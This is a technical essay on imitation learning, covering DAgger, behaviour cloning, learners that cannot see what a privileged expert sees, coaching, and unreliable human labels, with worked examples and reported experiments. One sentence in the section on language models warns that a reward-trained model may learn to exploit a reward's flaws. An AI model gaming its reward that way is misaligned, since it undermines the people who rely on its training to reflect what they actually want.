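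If the robot fails with probability $f$ and otherwise stacks slowly, a random attempt by the robot matches a random attempt by the person with probability $0.05f$. This probability is highest, at 5%, when the robot always fails ($f=1$).

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and its value depends on which comes first. The divergence from the robot to the person is infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, and about 3.0 if it always fails. The divergence from the person to the robot is infinite whatever the robot does, because the person often stacks quickly and the robot never does. If the robot had even a tiny fixed chance of stacking quickly, this divergence would also be lowest when the robot failed on all its other attempts.

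The third measure is less decisive. Suppose a judge sees one attempt, equally likely to come from the expert or the robot, and guesses who made it. The judge can be right 97.5% of the time whether the robot always fails or fails 5% of the time and stacks slowly otherwise, so always failing is only tied for best. It is the single best policy if the judge must instead give a probability and is scored logarithmically, as in the original form of adversarial training.

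Simple mimicry can work despite some differences in ability if the person operates the robot by remote control, so that the demonstrations use the robot's own body. An expert doing this would notice the robot slipping on the ledge and probably choose the road. If the person is bad at remote control, Christiano suggests imitating a person *assisted* by another program, which might handle the basic motions. These measures address physical differences, but a robot can also fail to learn something its body allows, because its policy class is too small or because training stopped at a poor solution.

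### Matching whole attempts and matching actions

Christiano's objective compares the distribution of the robot's attempts with the distribution of the person's. DAgger compares individual actions in states the learner has reached, and has no term for how often attempts succeed. A person who accidentally knocks over one pile in twenty still wouldn't answer "knock over the pile" when asked what to do next. So if the labels express what the expert intends, the argument that the robot should always fail because the human fails 5% of the time doesn't apply to DAgger.

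DAgger can still go wrong on the blocks in a different way. Suppose the label is a hand speed of 1. The robot's careful speed is then 0.3, since it takes 10 seconds instead of 3. Suppose also that the robot can move at full speed but cannot place blocks accurately at that speed. The squared error per label is 0.49 for the careful speed and 0 for full speed, so DAgger selects full speed. The pile collapses because the robot copies the person's movements without the skill that makes them succeed.

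If the robot's motors cannot exceed the careful speed, however, 0.3 is the closest it can get to every label. DAgger then trains it to stack the blocks slowly, which is the right result. Under Christiano's objective, the same robot should fail every time. Whether an ability gap harms DAgger therefore depends on whether the closest available action in each state also works for the learner.

The part of the argument that carries over is that one imperfect policy can be closer to the expert's than another without being more useful. Mimicry seems safe because the machine "never does anything you wouldn't do", but Christiano argues that an imperfect imitator doesn't guarantee this. He adds that one wouldn't want the guarantee, since it would rule out slow stacking, which the person never does. In the ledge example, taking the road would also break the rule of doing what the expert does.

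Neither *Against mimicry* nor Christiano's related posts mention DAgger. The closest in method is Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, in which people label a random sample of the cases a working system meets, choosing the sample only after the system has acted. This keeps the training data representative of the cases the system faces, which is also the purpose of DAgger. The label at the fork would still be wrong if the overseer simply named the action they would take. But Christiano describes the learner as trying to do what the evaluator would rate highly, and an evaluator who knew about the slipping could rate the road higher than the ledge.

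Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives the closest example, which involves a video game and a 2004 method by Abbeel and Ng. In this method, one program learns to distinguish a human expert's play from the learner's, and the learner tries to be classified as the expert. Suppose the expert sometimes collects a star, which the learner cannot learn to do. The program may then classify any player who collects a star as the expert. As a result, the learner pursues stars and scores very few points, even if it could have matched the expert's score by other means. Abbeel and Ng rule this out by assuming that the learner can optimise any reward of the relevant form as well as the expert can.

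DAgger would have the same trouble if the expert's labels kept steering towards the star. This is an inference from the example, and nobody in these posts tests it.

### The reply that a good predictor learns what it can

*Just Imitate Humans?* proposes recording how a group of people use a computer and training a program to predict their actions. The discussion of the post includes an objection to *Against mimicry*. According to the objection, a good approximation to optimal prediction will learn whatever human abilities it is able to learn, and results like the robot's would come from too little data or a poor approximation. On this view, wanting the imitator simply to solve the task is just wanting a safe and more capable kind of AI.

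This is a good reply if the program can eventually predict the human accurately. The post assumes it can, since the program's policy is chosen from a set "which includes the truth". This is the realizable case for DAgger. The second version of the ledge, where the learner makes mistakes in footing, would not arise, because with enough data the learner would learn to place its feet correctly and could then take the ledge safely.

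Otherwise the reply doesn't help, since learning everything it can may be what makes the learner fail. In the ledge example, the learner can easily learn which way to go at the fork but can't learn the footwork. Its expected cost is 64 if it copies the expert's choice at the fork perfectly, and about 37 if it tosses a coin there. Predicting that choice better makes the result worse until the footwork improves too. Letting the learner ask for help when it is uncertain wouldn't change this, because the expert always gives the same label at the fork, so a good predictor is certain of it.

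Another objection to the block example is that its measures treat all differences as equally large. A loss could count slow stacking as closer to fast stacking than a collapsed pile is. With the earth mover's distance, which weights each shift of probability between outcomes by how different the outcomes are, the best robot would stack slowly 95% of the time and fail 5% of the time. Similarly, jessicat (2016), in *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*, suggests scoring an imitator more heavily on the aspects of behaviour that people care about. For the blocks, this could mean scoring whether the pile stands and ignoring the time. Someone then has to specify which differences matter, and plain imitation was supposed to work without that information about the task. A score that only compares success rates would also reward the robot for failing 5% of the time, as the person does.

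Christiano first suggests maximising either outcomes or a rater's score for how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. A rater could give slow stacking a high score even though no person stacks that way. He calls maximisation sensible, but he wants to avoid some of the problems it may bring, so he keeps looking for ways to repair direct imitation.

### Demonstrations within the learner's reach

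The expert can also change what they demonstrate. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* turns this into a game between a human, Hugh, and two AI systems, Arthur and Eva. Hugh and Arthur each attempt the task, and Eva guesses who made which attempt. Hugh and Arthur each try to pass as the other, but Hugh must always complete the task.

In the block example, Eva would soon learn that only Hugh stacks blocks in 3 seconds. Hugh therefore slows to 10 seconds so that Eva will mistake him for Arthur. Arthur can now match a *successful* demonstration, and failing no longer helps him because Eva can tell success from failure. In the video game, Hugh stops collecting stars and looks for a high score by other means, and in the ledge example he takes the road.

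The scheme can teach Arthur what Christiano calls the intersection of his and Hugh's abilities, which may be much less than either can do alone. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, a learner with only the abilities they share cannot move at all. More exactly, training fails if Eva can divide the ways of doing the task into two groups, one for Hugh and one for Arthur, so that neither can learn any of the ways in the other's group.

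One complaint in the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?* is that this looks like the worst of both worlds, or at least no better than imitation. The first part is partly right, because Arthur gains nothing from a skill that Hugh lacks. But the second part is wrong for the ledge and the blocks, where ordinary imitation gives a learner that usually fails and the intersection gives one that succeeds, though more slowly.

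To adapt his behaviour, Hugh has to understand how Eva tells him apart from Arthur, and he may need AI assistance to do so. Eva and Arthur also need to be roughly matched in ability, as experiments with similar adversarial methods have found. Christiano admits that the procedure takes a lot of work, and proposes involving Hugh in only some of the decisions once the system is in use. These posts contain no experiment with a human who adapts in this way.

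An informal version is probably common already. According to Arbital, researchers tend to choose tasks that current systems can accomplish, by means those systems can imitate. This could make the failure look rarer in published experiments than it would be for someone who started with a fixed task and an outside expert. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, expects that imitation may simply stop working as it is scaled up, rather than become dangerous, and that people would then replace or supplement it. This is reassuring when failure is visible and does little harm, as with the blocks, but less so on a real ledge, where the first sign of failure would be a fall.

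### Coaching

He, Daumé and Eisner (2012), in *Imitation Learning by Coaching*, modify DAgger itself. They are concerned with experts that are hard to imitate, either because the policy class is too limited or because the expert knows something the learner cannot infer. A coach replaces the expert and gives labels that are easier for the current learner to fit. In round $i$, the label in state $s$ is

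$$\tilde\pi_i(s) = \arg\max_a\; \lambda_i\cdot \text{score}_{\pi_i}(s,a) - L(s,a) .$$

The score measures how strongly the learner's current policy favours an action, and $L$ is the action's immediate task loss. He et al. call the result the "hope action". The weight $\lambda_i$ sets how much the coach accommodates the learner's preferences, and it shrinks during training.

For example, suppose the expert's action has a loss of 0 and a score of 0.1, while another action has a loss of 0.2 and a score of 0.6. With $\lambda=1$, the totals are 0.1 and 0.4, so the coach demonstrates the easier action. With $\lambda=0.37$, they are about 0.04 and 0.02, so the coach demonstrates the expert's action.

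The main theorem replaces $\varepsilon_N$ in DAgger's bound with $\tilde\varepsilon_N$, the smallest average loss that any one policy in the class achieves against the coach's labels instead of the expert's. The bound is smaller if the coach's labels are easier to fit.

This advantage fades over many rounds. The proof assumes that the losses of different actions differ by at least some minimum amount, so the coach agrees with the expert once $\lambda_i$ is small enough. If that minimum is 0.01, the learner's parameters and features have length at most 1, and $\lambda_i=e^{-i}$, the two agree from the sixth round on. If coaching and DAgger visit the same states, $\tilde\varepsilon_N$ approaches DAgger's $\varepsilon_N$ as the number of rounds grows. Coaching can still do better if its easier early actions lead the learner to different states, or if training stops early.

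He et al. tested coaching on a task in which a program classifies an example by acquiring features one at a time and deciding when to stop and answer. The loss combines the cost of the features with the classifier's margin, which measures how far it scores the correct answer above the others. The expert knows the correct answer and picks the action with the lowest immediate loss. The learner must choose features without knowing the answer, so the expert's choices are very hard to copy.

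He and colleagues used three public datasets, of radar signals, handwritten digits and image segments, with random feature costs and seven settings of the trade-off between cost and accuracy. They began coaching with $\lambda=1$ in the second round and divided it by $e$ each round. On the digits, over 15 rounds, DAgger improved sharply in the second round, while coaching improved in smaller steps and reached a higher reward. The gain was modest, since the reward scale for this comparison runs only from about 0.40 to 0.55, and the results appear as curves without a table of scores. Coaching did better than DAgger in almost all settings across the three datasets, but its policies remained much worse than the expert. They attribute this gap to the limited policy class and suggest nonlinear policies.

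The experiment supports coaching when labels are hard to predict, but the label at the fork is easy to predict. The coach uses the expert's labels unchanged in the first round, so the learner already favours the ledge after that round. The ledge then has both the higher score and the lower loss, and the coach suggests it over the road. Replacing the immediate loss with the expert's cost-to-go would not change this. The coach would need information about how the learner performs after the fork.

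That performance can also change during training. If practice reduced the learner's slip rate from one step in 20 to one in 200, the right label would change from "road" to "ledge". A coach who followed the learner's progress could switch labels, although it could take as many new labels as old ones to outweigh the "road" labels. The learner would also need somewhere safe to practise, because it can't improve on the ledge if it always takes the road.

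## An expert that sees what the learner cannot

A learner can have all the skill it needs and still be unable to copy the expert, because the expert has more information. Researchers call such an expert privileged. The expert's extra information was part of the difficulty in He and colleagues' experiment on choosing features.

Privileged experts are common because simulators make them easy to build. A simulator stores the exact position of every object, and a planner or a reinforcement learning algorithm can find good actions from those positions much more easily than from camera images. DAgger then trains a second policy, which sees only the images, to copy those actions. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) calls this procedure privileged expert distillation and cites successes with it in autonomous driving and robotics. The procedure works because it separates learning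 to see from learning to act, but it fails when good behaviour depends on something the learner doesn't know.

### The learner copies an average

Suppose a road forks around a building and one branch is blocked. The expert knows which one, but the learner sees the same picture either way. If the expert says "left" in a fraction $p$ of runs and the learner goes left with probability $q$, the learner's expected logarithmic loss at the fork is

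$$-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q).$$

The loss is smallest when $q=p$. If 70% of the labels are "left", the learner goes left 70% of the time, whichever branch is blocked. Its loss is then 0.61, and no further training can reduce it.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove this in general. If $S$ is the full state and $o$ is the part of it that the learner observes, the policy with the lowest loss is

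$$\pi_{\text{IL}}(a\mid o)=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi^*(a\mid S)\,\big|\,o\big],$$

which is the expert's policy averaged over everything the learner cannot see. The proof lets the learner use any rule at all that depends only on $o$, so a larger network would not help.

The learner guesses differently under other losses. With the 0-1 loss, it always takes the more common branch. With squared error on a steering angle, it predicts the average label, so equal numbers of labels at −1 and 1 give an angle of 0 and the car drives straight into the building.

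The average also depends on which states the data contain. *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington, Lavington and colleagues, 2020) analyses a learner that collects its own data, as DAgger's does. If the policy class is flexible enough and the updates are exact, repeated retraining converges to the expert's policy averaged over the states the learner itself visits.

If a sign before the fork shows which branch is blocked, the learner should stop and read it. But the expert already knows which branch is blocked, so it never gives the label "read the sign". Because the learner imitates the average of the expert's labels, more labels won't teach it to read the sign. It will guess at the fork unless the expert's route happens to pass the sign. The expert also never recommends asking a question, or a cautious action that is second best in every hidden case, so the learner won't learn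 those either.

So the policy is bad even though it minimises the imitation loss and each label is what the expert would do. In DAgger's guarantee, $\varepsilon_N$ stays above zero however long training lasts. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) also notes in its definitions that the student generally cannot achieve the privileged teacher's best policy.

The harm can still be small, as it seems to have been in the Mario experiment. Averaging does little harm if the hidden facts seldom change the expert's action, or if a wrong guess has minor consequences.

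### The poisoned doors

In the main example of Weihs and colleagues, an agent faces $N$ doors. The first opens only with a fixed code and gives a reward of 1. One of the others, chosen at random in each run, gives 2, and the rest give −2. The expert knows which door gives 2 and opens it immediately.

The learner cannot tell the unlocked doors apart, so it copies the average and opens one of them at random. Its expected reward is

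$$\frac{1}{N-1}\cdot 2+\frac{N-2}{N-1}\cdot(-2)=-\frac{2(N-3)}{N-1}.$$

With four doors, the imitator's expected reward is −2/3. Opening the locked door gives a reward of 1, so the learner would do better by 5/3 if it ignored the expert's choice and learned the code. With ten doors, the imitator's expected reward falls to −1.56.

| Policy with four doors | Disagrees with the expert | Expected reward |
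|---|---|---|
| Open an unlocked door at random | in 2/3 of runs | −0.67 |
| Enter the code at the locked door | in every run | 1 |

Of the two policies, the one with the lower imitation loss earns the lower reward. DAgger's bound is exact here if a run counts as a single choice of door, so that $T = 1$. A wrong door lowers the reward from 2 to −2, so $u = 4$ and $uT\varepsilon_N = 4\cdot1\cdot\frac23 = \frac83$. Subtracting this from the expert's reward of 2 gives the learner's expected reward, $-\frac23$.

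A learner that used the costs would avoid this mistake. The locked door costs 1 compared with the expert's choice, while a random unlocked door costs 8/3 on average. AggreVaTe would therefore choose the locked door, provided the expert can enter the code when it finishes the run.

Weihs and colleagues trained agents on the four-door problem with a ten-digit code in which each digit had three possible values, giving 59,049 codes. They also tested grids in which an agent has to cross rivers of lava while seeing only the squares near it. In one version the grid is dark until the agent uses a light switch. The expert in that version plans routes from the full map whether or not the light is on, so it never gives the label "use the switch". The best possible score on the lava tasks is 1.

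| Training method | Poisoned doors | Lava | Dark lava with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | −0.59 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Copying while the expert acts | −0.62 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DAgger, then reinforcement learning | −0.45 | 0.32 | 0 |
| ADVISOR (the researchers' method) | 1 | 0.18 | 0.80 |

Each score estimates the best result from ten random choices of training settings, which probably explains why the imitators scored slightly above −2/3 on the doors. Reinforcement learning scored 0 there, the reward for a wrong code. Starting with DAgger made reinforcement learning worse, because the agent first had to unlearn the habit of opening an unlocked door.

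On the lit lava grid, where the switch plays no part, DAgger also did much worse than copying the expert's own runs. The researchers report several such cases but don't isolate the cause. One possible cause is that a partly trained policy steps into the lava early and so collects few labels from the rest of the grid.

The results were more mixed on larger tasks. When an agent had to find a named kind of object in a simulated home, DAgger's expert knew the shortest path to it, while the agent had to search. DAgger succeeded in 13.6% of runs and reinforcement learning in 31.6%. But DAgger did better in a task where three agents with limited vision had to cover three landmarks, with an average reward of −416.7 against −456.0 for reinforcement learning. The error from averaging over what the learner cannot see can be smaller than the error that remains after reinforcement learning with limited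 training.

### Looking before acting

Warrington and colleagues test the same failure in two small grids, where the reward is −2 for each step, 20 for reaching the goal and −100 for hitting a hazard. In Frozen Lake, the learner cannot see a patch of weak ice, so it should walk round the lake. In Tiger Door, it doesn't know which of two places holds the goal and which holds the tiger, but it can press a button to find out. The experts know these locations from the start.

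| Average reward | Expert | Learner that copies the expert | Best policy for the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 10.66 | −26.6 | 4 |
| Tiger Door | 6 | −54 | 2 |

On the lake, the learner walks straight across, as the expert would on average, and these figures imply that it falls through in roughly one run in three. The Tiger Door result is what guessing with a coin toss would give. Taking seven steps to the goal returns $20-14=6$ and taking seven steps to the tiger returns $-100-14=-114$, so the mean is −54. Pressing the button would take two more steps and give the learner a return of 2, which is 4 less than the expert gets and 56 more than guessing gives.

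Knowing the costs would fix the poisoned doors but not Tiger Door. Suppose the learner stands in front of the two places and can also wait for one step. AggreVaTe scores each action as if the expert took over afterwards. Choosing a side at random has an average value of −40. Waiting has a value of 18, because it costs 2 and the expert then walks to the goal. Going back to press the button costs 4, so its value is 16. The learner waits, and at the next step the same comparison makes it wait again.

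The expert's cost-to-go includes the button's cost but no benefit from the information, because the expert already has it. In decision theory, QMDP is the rule that values each action as if all the hidden facts became known right after it. Choudhury and colleagues proved earlier that interactive imitation over histories with such costs converges to QMDP.

### Two repairs that need a reward

Warrington and colleagues change the expert. Their method, A2D (adaptive asymmetric DAgger), lets the learner act, trains it to copy the expert, and then adjusts the expert to increase the *learner's* reward. Over many rounds, the expert learns to walk around the lake even though it can see the ice, and the learner can copy that. A2D found the best policy for the learner in both grids, using about as much experience as training the privileged expert alone took. Reinforcement learning directly from the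 images did not find a good policy with the same amount of experience.

The paper also gives a condition under which no repair is needed. If, for every optimal expert, the learner can exactly reproduce the expert's actions in the states it visits, then copying any of these experts leads to an optimal policy. The paper describes this condition as unlikely in practice. If even a small difference remains, the learner's reward can be arbitrarily low.

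ADVISOR keeps the expert fixed and adjusts how much the agent imitates it in each state. It trains an auxiliary policy by imitation alone, alongside the main policy, and measures the KL divergence $d$ from the expert's action to the auxiliary policy's prediction. Imitation gets a weight of $e^{-\alpha d}$, and reinforcement learning gets the rest. At the choice between three unlocked doors, the auxiliary policy gives each a probability of 1/3, so $d=\ln 3$. With $\alpha=4$, imitation has a weight of $3^{-4}$, or about 0.012. Once the agent has chosen the locked door, the next digit of the code is the same in every run, so $d$ is close to 0 and imitation gets nearly all the weight. The agent can therefore learn the code from the expert and the choice of door from the reward.

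Both repairs need the task reward, which DAgger was meant to work without. A2D also needs an expert it can retrain, which rules out a fixed route planner or a person. ADVISOR can use such experts, but where the learner cannot predict their actions, it has to rely on trial and error, which is slow if success is rare.

### When the history reveals what is hidden

Interaction does help against a different problem, in which the learner draws false conclusions from its own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A model learns to predict the behaviour of an expert who always knows which box to open. In the training data, the expert's choice of box 1 is therefore conclusive evidence that the prize is there.

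When the model chooses, it has no information and picks a box at random. If it then treats its own choice like the expert's, it predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, whichever box it picked, although the correct probability is still 1/2. The model should treat its own action as an intervention, which can change what happens next but is not evidence about where the prize already was. If the frog then appears, the model should treat that as evidence.

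Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, study a repeated version with five arms to pull, one of them correct for the whole run. After each pull the learner gets feedback that is sometimes wrong. Let $c$ be the correct arm, $a_i$ the $i$-th pull and $o_i$ the feedback on it. After a history $h$, the two methods lead to different beliefs about $c$:

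$$p_{\text{clone}}(c\mid h)\propto\prod_i \pi^*(a_i\mid c)\,P(o_i\mid c,a_i),\qquad p_{\text{DAgger}}(c\mid h)\propto\prod_i P(o_i\mid c,a_i).$$

The extra factor in the first belief would be right if the expert had made the earlier choices.

Suppose the expert pulls the correct arm 90% of the time and each of the other four 2.5% of the time, and the feedback is right 80% of the time. The learner pulls arm 1 and receives feedback that it was wrong. This feedback is four times as likely if arm 1 is wrong as if it is correct. But a pull of arm 1 by the *expert* would be 36 times as likely if arm 1 were correct as if arm 2 were. The cloned learner treats its own pull as if the expert had made it, so each time this happens, its odds for arm 1 over arm 2 rise by a factor of 36/4 = 9.

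Swamy and colleagues call this latching. In one setting, their cloned learner was still repeating its first random choice after 2,000 pulls and was right one time in five. Cloning worked in other settings, but a small change in the reliability of the expert or the feedback could make it fail. In the example, feedback that is right 99% of the time would change the factor from 9 to $36/99$, or about 0.36, and the learner would move on to another choice.

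DAgger removes the extra factor because the expert labels histories that the learner produced. After "arm 1, wrong", most of the labels name other arms, so the learner is trained to treat its own earlier choice as having no predictive value. The interactive learner in these experiments matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. Swamy and colleagues say that counterfactual teaching, the remedy from Ortega and colleagues, is equivalent to forward training, DAgger's predecessor, with the logarithmic loss.

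### The difference between the arms and the doors

The averaging result also holds for the five arms. On the first pull, DAgger's learner picks each arm with probability 1/5. After that, apart from the expert's errors, it picks each arm with the probability that the arm is correct, given the evidence so far. Ortega and colleagues point out that this is Thompson sampling, a standard way of exploring.

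Guessing works with the arms because each guess gives the learner evidence and a wrong one wastes only one pull. Swamy and colleagues call the requirements identifiability, meaning that the history eventually reveals the hidden context, and recoverability, meaning that the learner can make up for early mistakes. They show that under suitable versions of these conditions, interactive imitation matches or nearly matches the expert's *average* performance over a long run.

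The poisoned doors fail the second requirement because the run ends when the learner guesses. In Tiger Door, the learner can get the information only by pressing the button, which the expert never does. The history therefore has to become informative through actions the expert would take in at least one hidden case, and before the learner makes a mistake it can't undo.

Meeting these conditions doesn't make the learner efficient. Suppose there are 100 arms, with perfect feedback and a perfect expert. The learner tries arms in random order and makes 49.5 wrong pulls on average before finding the correct one. Wrong pulls make up about 2.5% of a run of 2,000 pulls, but most of a run of 60. A single pull of an extra arm that revealed the correct one would be enough, but the expert would never pull it because it gives no reward.

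Another example from Weihs and colleagues has the same weakness. An agent that can see only a short distance starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end. The expert walks straight to the goal. Half its labels are "left" and half "right", so the learner takes random steps until it sees an end. If the ends are 10 squares away and the agent sees one square ahead, this takes 81 steps on average, whereas walking steadily in either direction takes 9. Latching would even help here, because a cloned learner that repeats its first step gets to an end quickly. But if the goal isn't there, the learner would have no example of what to do next.

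The hidden facts must also stay the same long enough for the learner to use earlier feedback, which would be useless if the correct arm changed at every pull. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) allows the hidden variable to change during a run and treats the setting of Swamy and colleagues as a special case.

### Confidence copied from people

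People who write text have information that a language model lacks, so the averaging result also applies to a model that learns by cloning human writing. Suppose the training data contain interviews in which people state the month they were born, and 2% say they don't know. When asked to continue an interview with a stranger, the model names a month 98% of the time, in the same confident tone as the people in the data, and about one in 12 of those answers is correct. It says it doesn't know as often as those people did, which is much too rarely for a model that can only guess the stranger's birth month.

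In effect, the model draws a value for the missing fact from its own expectations, then writes like a person who had observed it. It should have asked, or said that it didn't know. Nothing in the output shows that it guessed, so someone who forgets to supply a fact gets no warning. Conversely, a model that knows more than the writers will ask questions it can already answer. Similarly, a model that lacks a skill people have, such as mental arithmetic, will use a calculator only as often as they do, even though it needs one more often.

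Would it help to have people relabel the model's own text, as DAgger does? It depends on what the label expresses.

- If the person writes what they would say themselves, the label for "When were you born?" is still a month. The model averages over these labels as before, and more of them do not teach it to ask.
- If the model has already stated something false, the label can be a correction. This addresses the problem that Ortega and colleagues describe, which they illustrate with an imaginary fast-food assistant that goes back to offering cheeseburgers after a customer has told it twice that the menu is tacos. The model can learn that its own statements are not evidence, though it may still make the first false statement.
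- If the person writes what someone with only the model's knowledge should say, the label is "I don't know", and this would cure the problem. But the person then has to know what the model knows, and this may differ from one model to the next.

The third kind of label changes the expert, much as A2D does, while reinforcement learning changes the incentive. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0, guessing a month at random scores −0.83 on average, so the model does better to say it doesn't know. The reward must measure what people care about, or the model may learn to exploit the reward's flaws. Distillation between language models is also limited by what the student can't see. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that a student without the teacher's extra context learns the average of the teacher's predictions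 over the possible contexts.

### When to distil and when to use reinforcement learning

Song and colleagues ask when a privileged expert is worth copying if the learner's observations are good but imperfect. Their answer depends on how random the environment is. They exclude tasks that need deliberate information-gathering, where they accept that distillation fails.

Suppose a learner sees a hidden value, one of two, through a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time. If the value never changes, the majority of five readings is wrong less than 1% of the time. If the environment redraws the value at every step, earlier readings carry no information about the current value, and the learner will misjudge it in about 10 steps out of 100 however long its memory is. Song and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast. When the environment is deterministic, a learner with a long enough history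 does only slightly worse than the expert, and the gap doesn't grow with the length of the task. When the environment is random, there are problems in which no amount of memory lets the learner reproduce the expert's runs. Reinforcement learning looks for the best policy that the available readings allow, so it doesn't have to reproduce those runs.

They tested this on simulated walking and running, with learners that saw the last few observations. Without added noise, DAgger reached the best final performance on all three bodies (a two-legged walker, a dog and a humanoid). It also took less time than reinforcement learning, even counting the time to train the expert. With random noise added to the motors of the dog and the humanoid, reinforcement learning generally gained on DAgger as the noise increased. Giving the learner more past observations sometimes helped reinforcement learning but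 not DAgger.

The same experiments bear on the argument about cloning and long tasks. Song and colleagues found that the gap between the cloned policy and the expert grew strongly between 50 and 450 steps, while DAgger's gap grew more weakly. This differs from the result of Foster and colleagues, whose learner could represent the expert exactly. Song and colleagues suggest that errors build up more because of misspecification than because of a shortage of data. With a privileged expert, interaction therefore still has an advantage over cloning, although neither can remove the underlying gap.

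*Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) found that DAgger learned faster at first but then levelled off below reinforcement learning in every environment. The reinforcement learning method also used the privileged information, but only to estimate how good the learner's actions were. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) similarly trains robots to look for information. During training, the value estimates have access to the true state, while the policy has only its own history. Because the values describe what happens when the learner itself continues, an action such as looking behind an obstacle gets credit for the success that follows. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) aims to teach exploration through distillation itself.

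Another option is to follow the expert less closely whenever the learner is uncertain, but the measure of uncertainty must account for what the learner cannot see. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026), a study of driving, measures uncertainty by how much several networks' predictions of the next observation differ, and finds that this fails when something blocks the view. Presumably the networks can all predict the blocked view correctly without knowing what is behind the obstacle.

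If a team chooses distillation, the best expert for the task may not be the best one to copy. Song and colleagues trained experts with different amounts of motor noise and distilled each of them in an environment with a noise level of 0.2. Some experts trained with more noise produced better learners than the expert trained at 0.2, by a wide margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog. They attribute this to a noisier expert taking more similar actions in similar states, so it matters less if the learner confuses those states. The effect disappeared when the environment had no noise.

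They regard this as a lightweight version of methods like A2D, which also adapt the expert to the learner. On the frozen lake, an expert that itself slipped would stay further from the weak ice, so its labels would be safer to copy. In Tiger Door, though, slipping would give the expert no reason to press the button, because it would still know where the tiger is.

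## Human corrections given after the fact

A human expert can give the learner bad labels even when the learner can see everything the expert knows and can acquire all the expert's skills. This is because people mostly act on feedback. When driving, they turn the wheel a little, see what the car does, and adjust. Someone labeling a recorded run has to decide how far to turn the wheel without seeing the effect.

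Suppose $x$ is a car's distance from the middle of the lane, and steering by $a$ changes it to $x+a$. A driver at the wheel chooses $a=-0.8x$, which removes four fifths of the error at each step. The same driver, watching a video, misjudges the scale of the controls and gives a correction three times as large, $a=-2.4x$. A learner that copies these labels perfectly goes from $x$ to $-1.4x$. If it starts 10 cm to the right, it is next 14 cm to the left, then about 20 cm to the right, and the error keeps growing. Its imitation loss is zero, and DAgger's guarantee still holds. At the wheel, the driver would have noticed the first overshoot and steered less sharply.

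### The pilot study

Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) tried DAgger with real people in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, the paper that also contains the two-action tree. Ten UC Berkeley students, who were familiar with robotics but not with the algorithms, each taught a robot arm to separate one object from a cluster of four on a table. The arm could rotate by up to 1.5 degrees and extend or retract by up to 1 cm per step, and the policy was a neural network that took an overhead view of the table as input. An attempt succeeded if the centre of at least one object ended up 10 cm or more from the centres of all the others.

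The students watched a trained robot do the task and practised each way of teaching five times. They then gave 20 demonstrations by driving the robot with a game controller, and both methods used these. They gave another 40 demonstrations for behaviour cloning and, for DAgger, labelled 40 of the robot's own runs in two rounds of 20. The order of the two methods varied between students. To label a run, a student watched a video of it at half speed and used a mouse to show how the robot should have moved, while an overlay displayed the size of the movement. The session took about two hours.

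The researchers tested each policy from 30 new starting arrangements. They also measured how far each policy's actions were from the human's on ten held-out runs from its own dataset.

| After 60 demonstrations | Behaviour cloning | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | about 60% | about 40% |
| Test error, extension (mm) | 2.1 ± 0.2 | 3.4 ± 1.0 |
| Test error, rotation (radians) | 0.009 ± 0.001 | 0.014 ± 0.003 |

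Five of the participants then each drove the robot through five demonstrations and afterwards tried to reproduce their own controls in the video interface. The correlation between the original and reproduced controls was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for extension, where 1 would be a perfect match. Squaring these figures shows that the reproduced controls accounted for 36% of the variation in how people had rotated the arm and about 5% in how they had extended it.

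### What ten students can show

The gap in success is probably real for this task and this interface. Each method produced ten policies, and each policy was tested 30 times, so the standard error of the difference due to chance in the tests is about 4 percentage points, much less than the 20-point gap. Every student also taught with both methods, so the gap can't be explained by one method having better teachers.

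It is less clear how far this result generalizes, because the students had labelled only five practice runs and DAgger ran for only two rounds. In the go-kart experiment, a human's labels were good enough for DAgger to stop the kart falling off the track. Laskey, Lee and Goldberg (2017) recall in *DART*, a blog post about a later method, that DAgger taught an earlier robot to grasp objects in clutter with a 90% success rate from 160 demonstrations. When they tried to retrain that robot with other people, most found the labelling very hard. So some people can label well, perhaps with practice, but a method that needs such people is less useful.

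The gap has another possible explanation. The robot's partly trained policies took it to places across the table where the right move was to back away or change direction sharply, while the students' own demonstrations stayed near the path the task required. DAgger's policies might therefore have done worse even with perfect labels, as they did in the example of the point on the plane.

We can't use the test errors to distinguish between the two explanations, because DAgger's held-out runs contained both the harder states and the less reliable labels. Even a policy that always chose the right action would score badly against wrong labels. The differences are also small, about 1.3 and 1.6 standard errors if we treat the two sets of figures as independent.

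The matching test is better evidence, because the participants had steered all of those runs themselves and the states were ordinary. But it covers 25 runs by five people, and nobody checked how consistently they would have used the controller if they had driven the same run twice. A correlation can also be low because there is little variation to predict. If people extended the arm at nearly the same speed throughout, small errors with the mouse would be enough to produce the correlation of 0.22. I think the test is fair evidence that the labels were unreliable, but it gives no estimate of how much of the 20-point gap they caused. Having a competent program label the same robot runs would provide one.

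The kind of error people make also matters. Random errors average out with more data, as they did in the grid worlds, but more data won't help with a driver whose corrections are always three times too large. Laskey and colleagues suspect that labelling after the fact adds systematic errors like this.

### Reaching bad states in order to learn from them

DAgger gets a label for the edge of the road only once the learner has driven there. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real machine, if an unfinished policy causes damage in 2% of its runs, the chance of damage at least once in 40 runs is about 55%.

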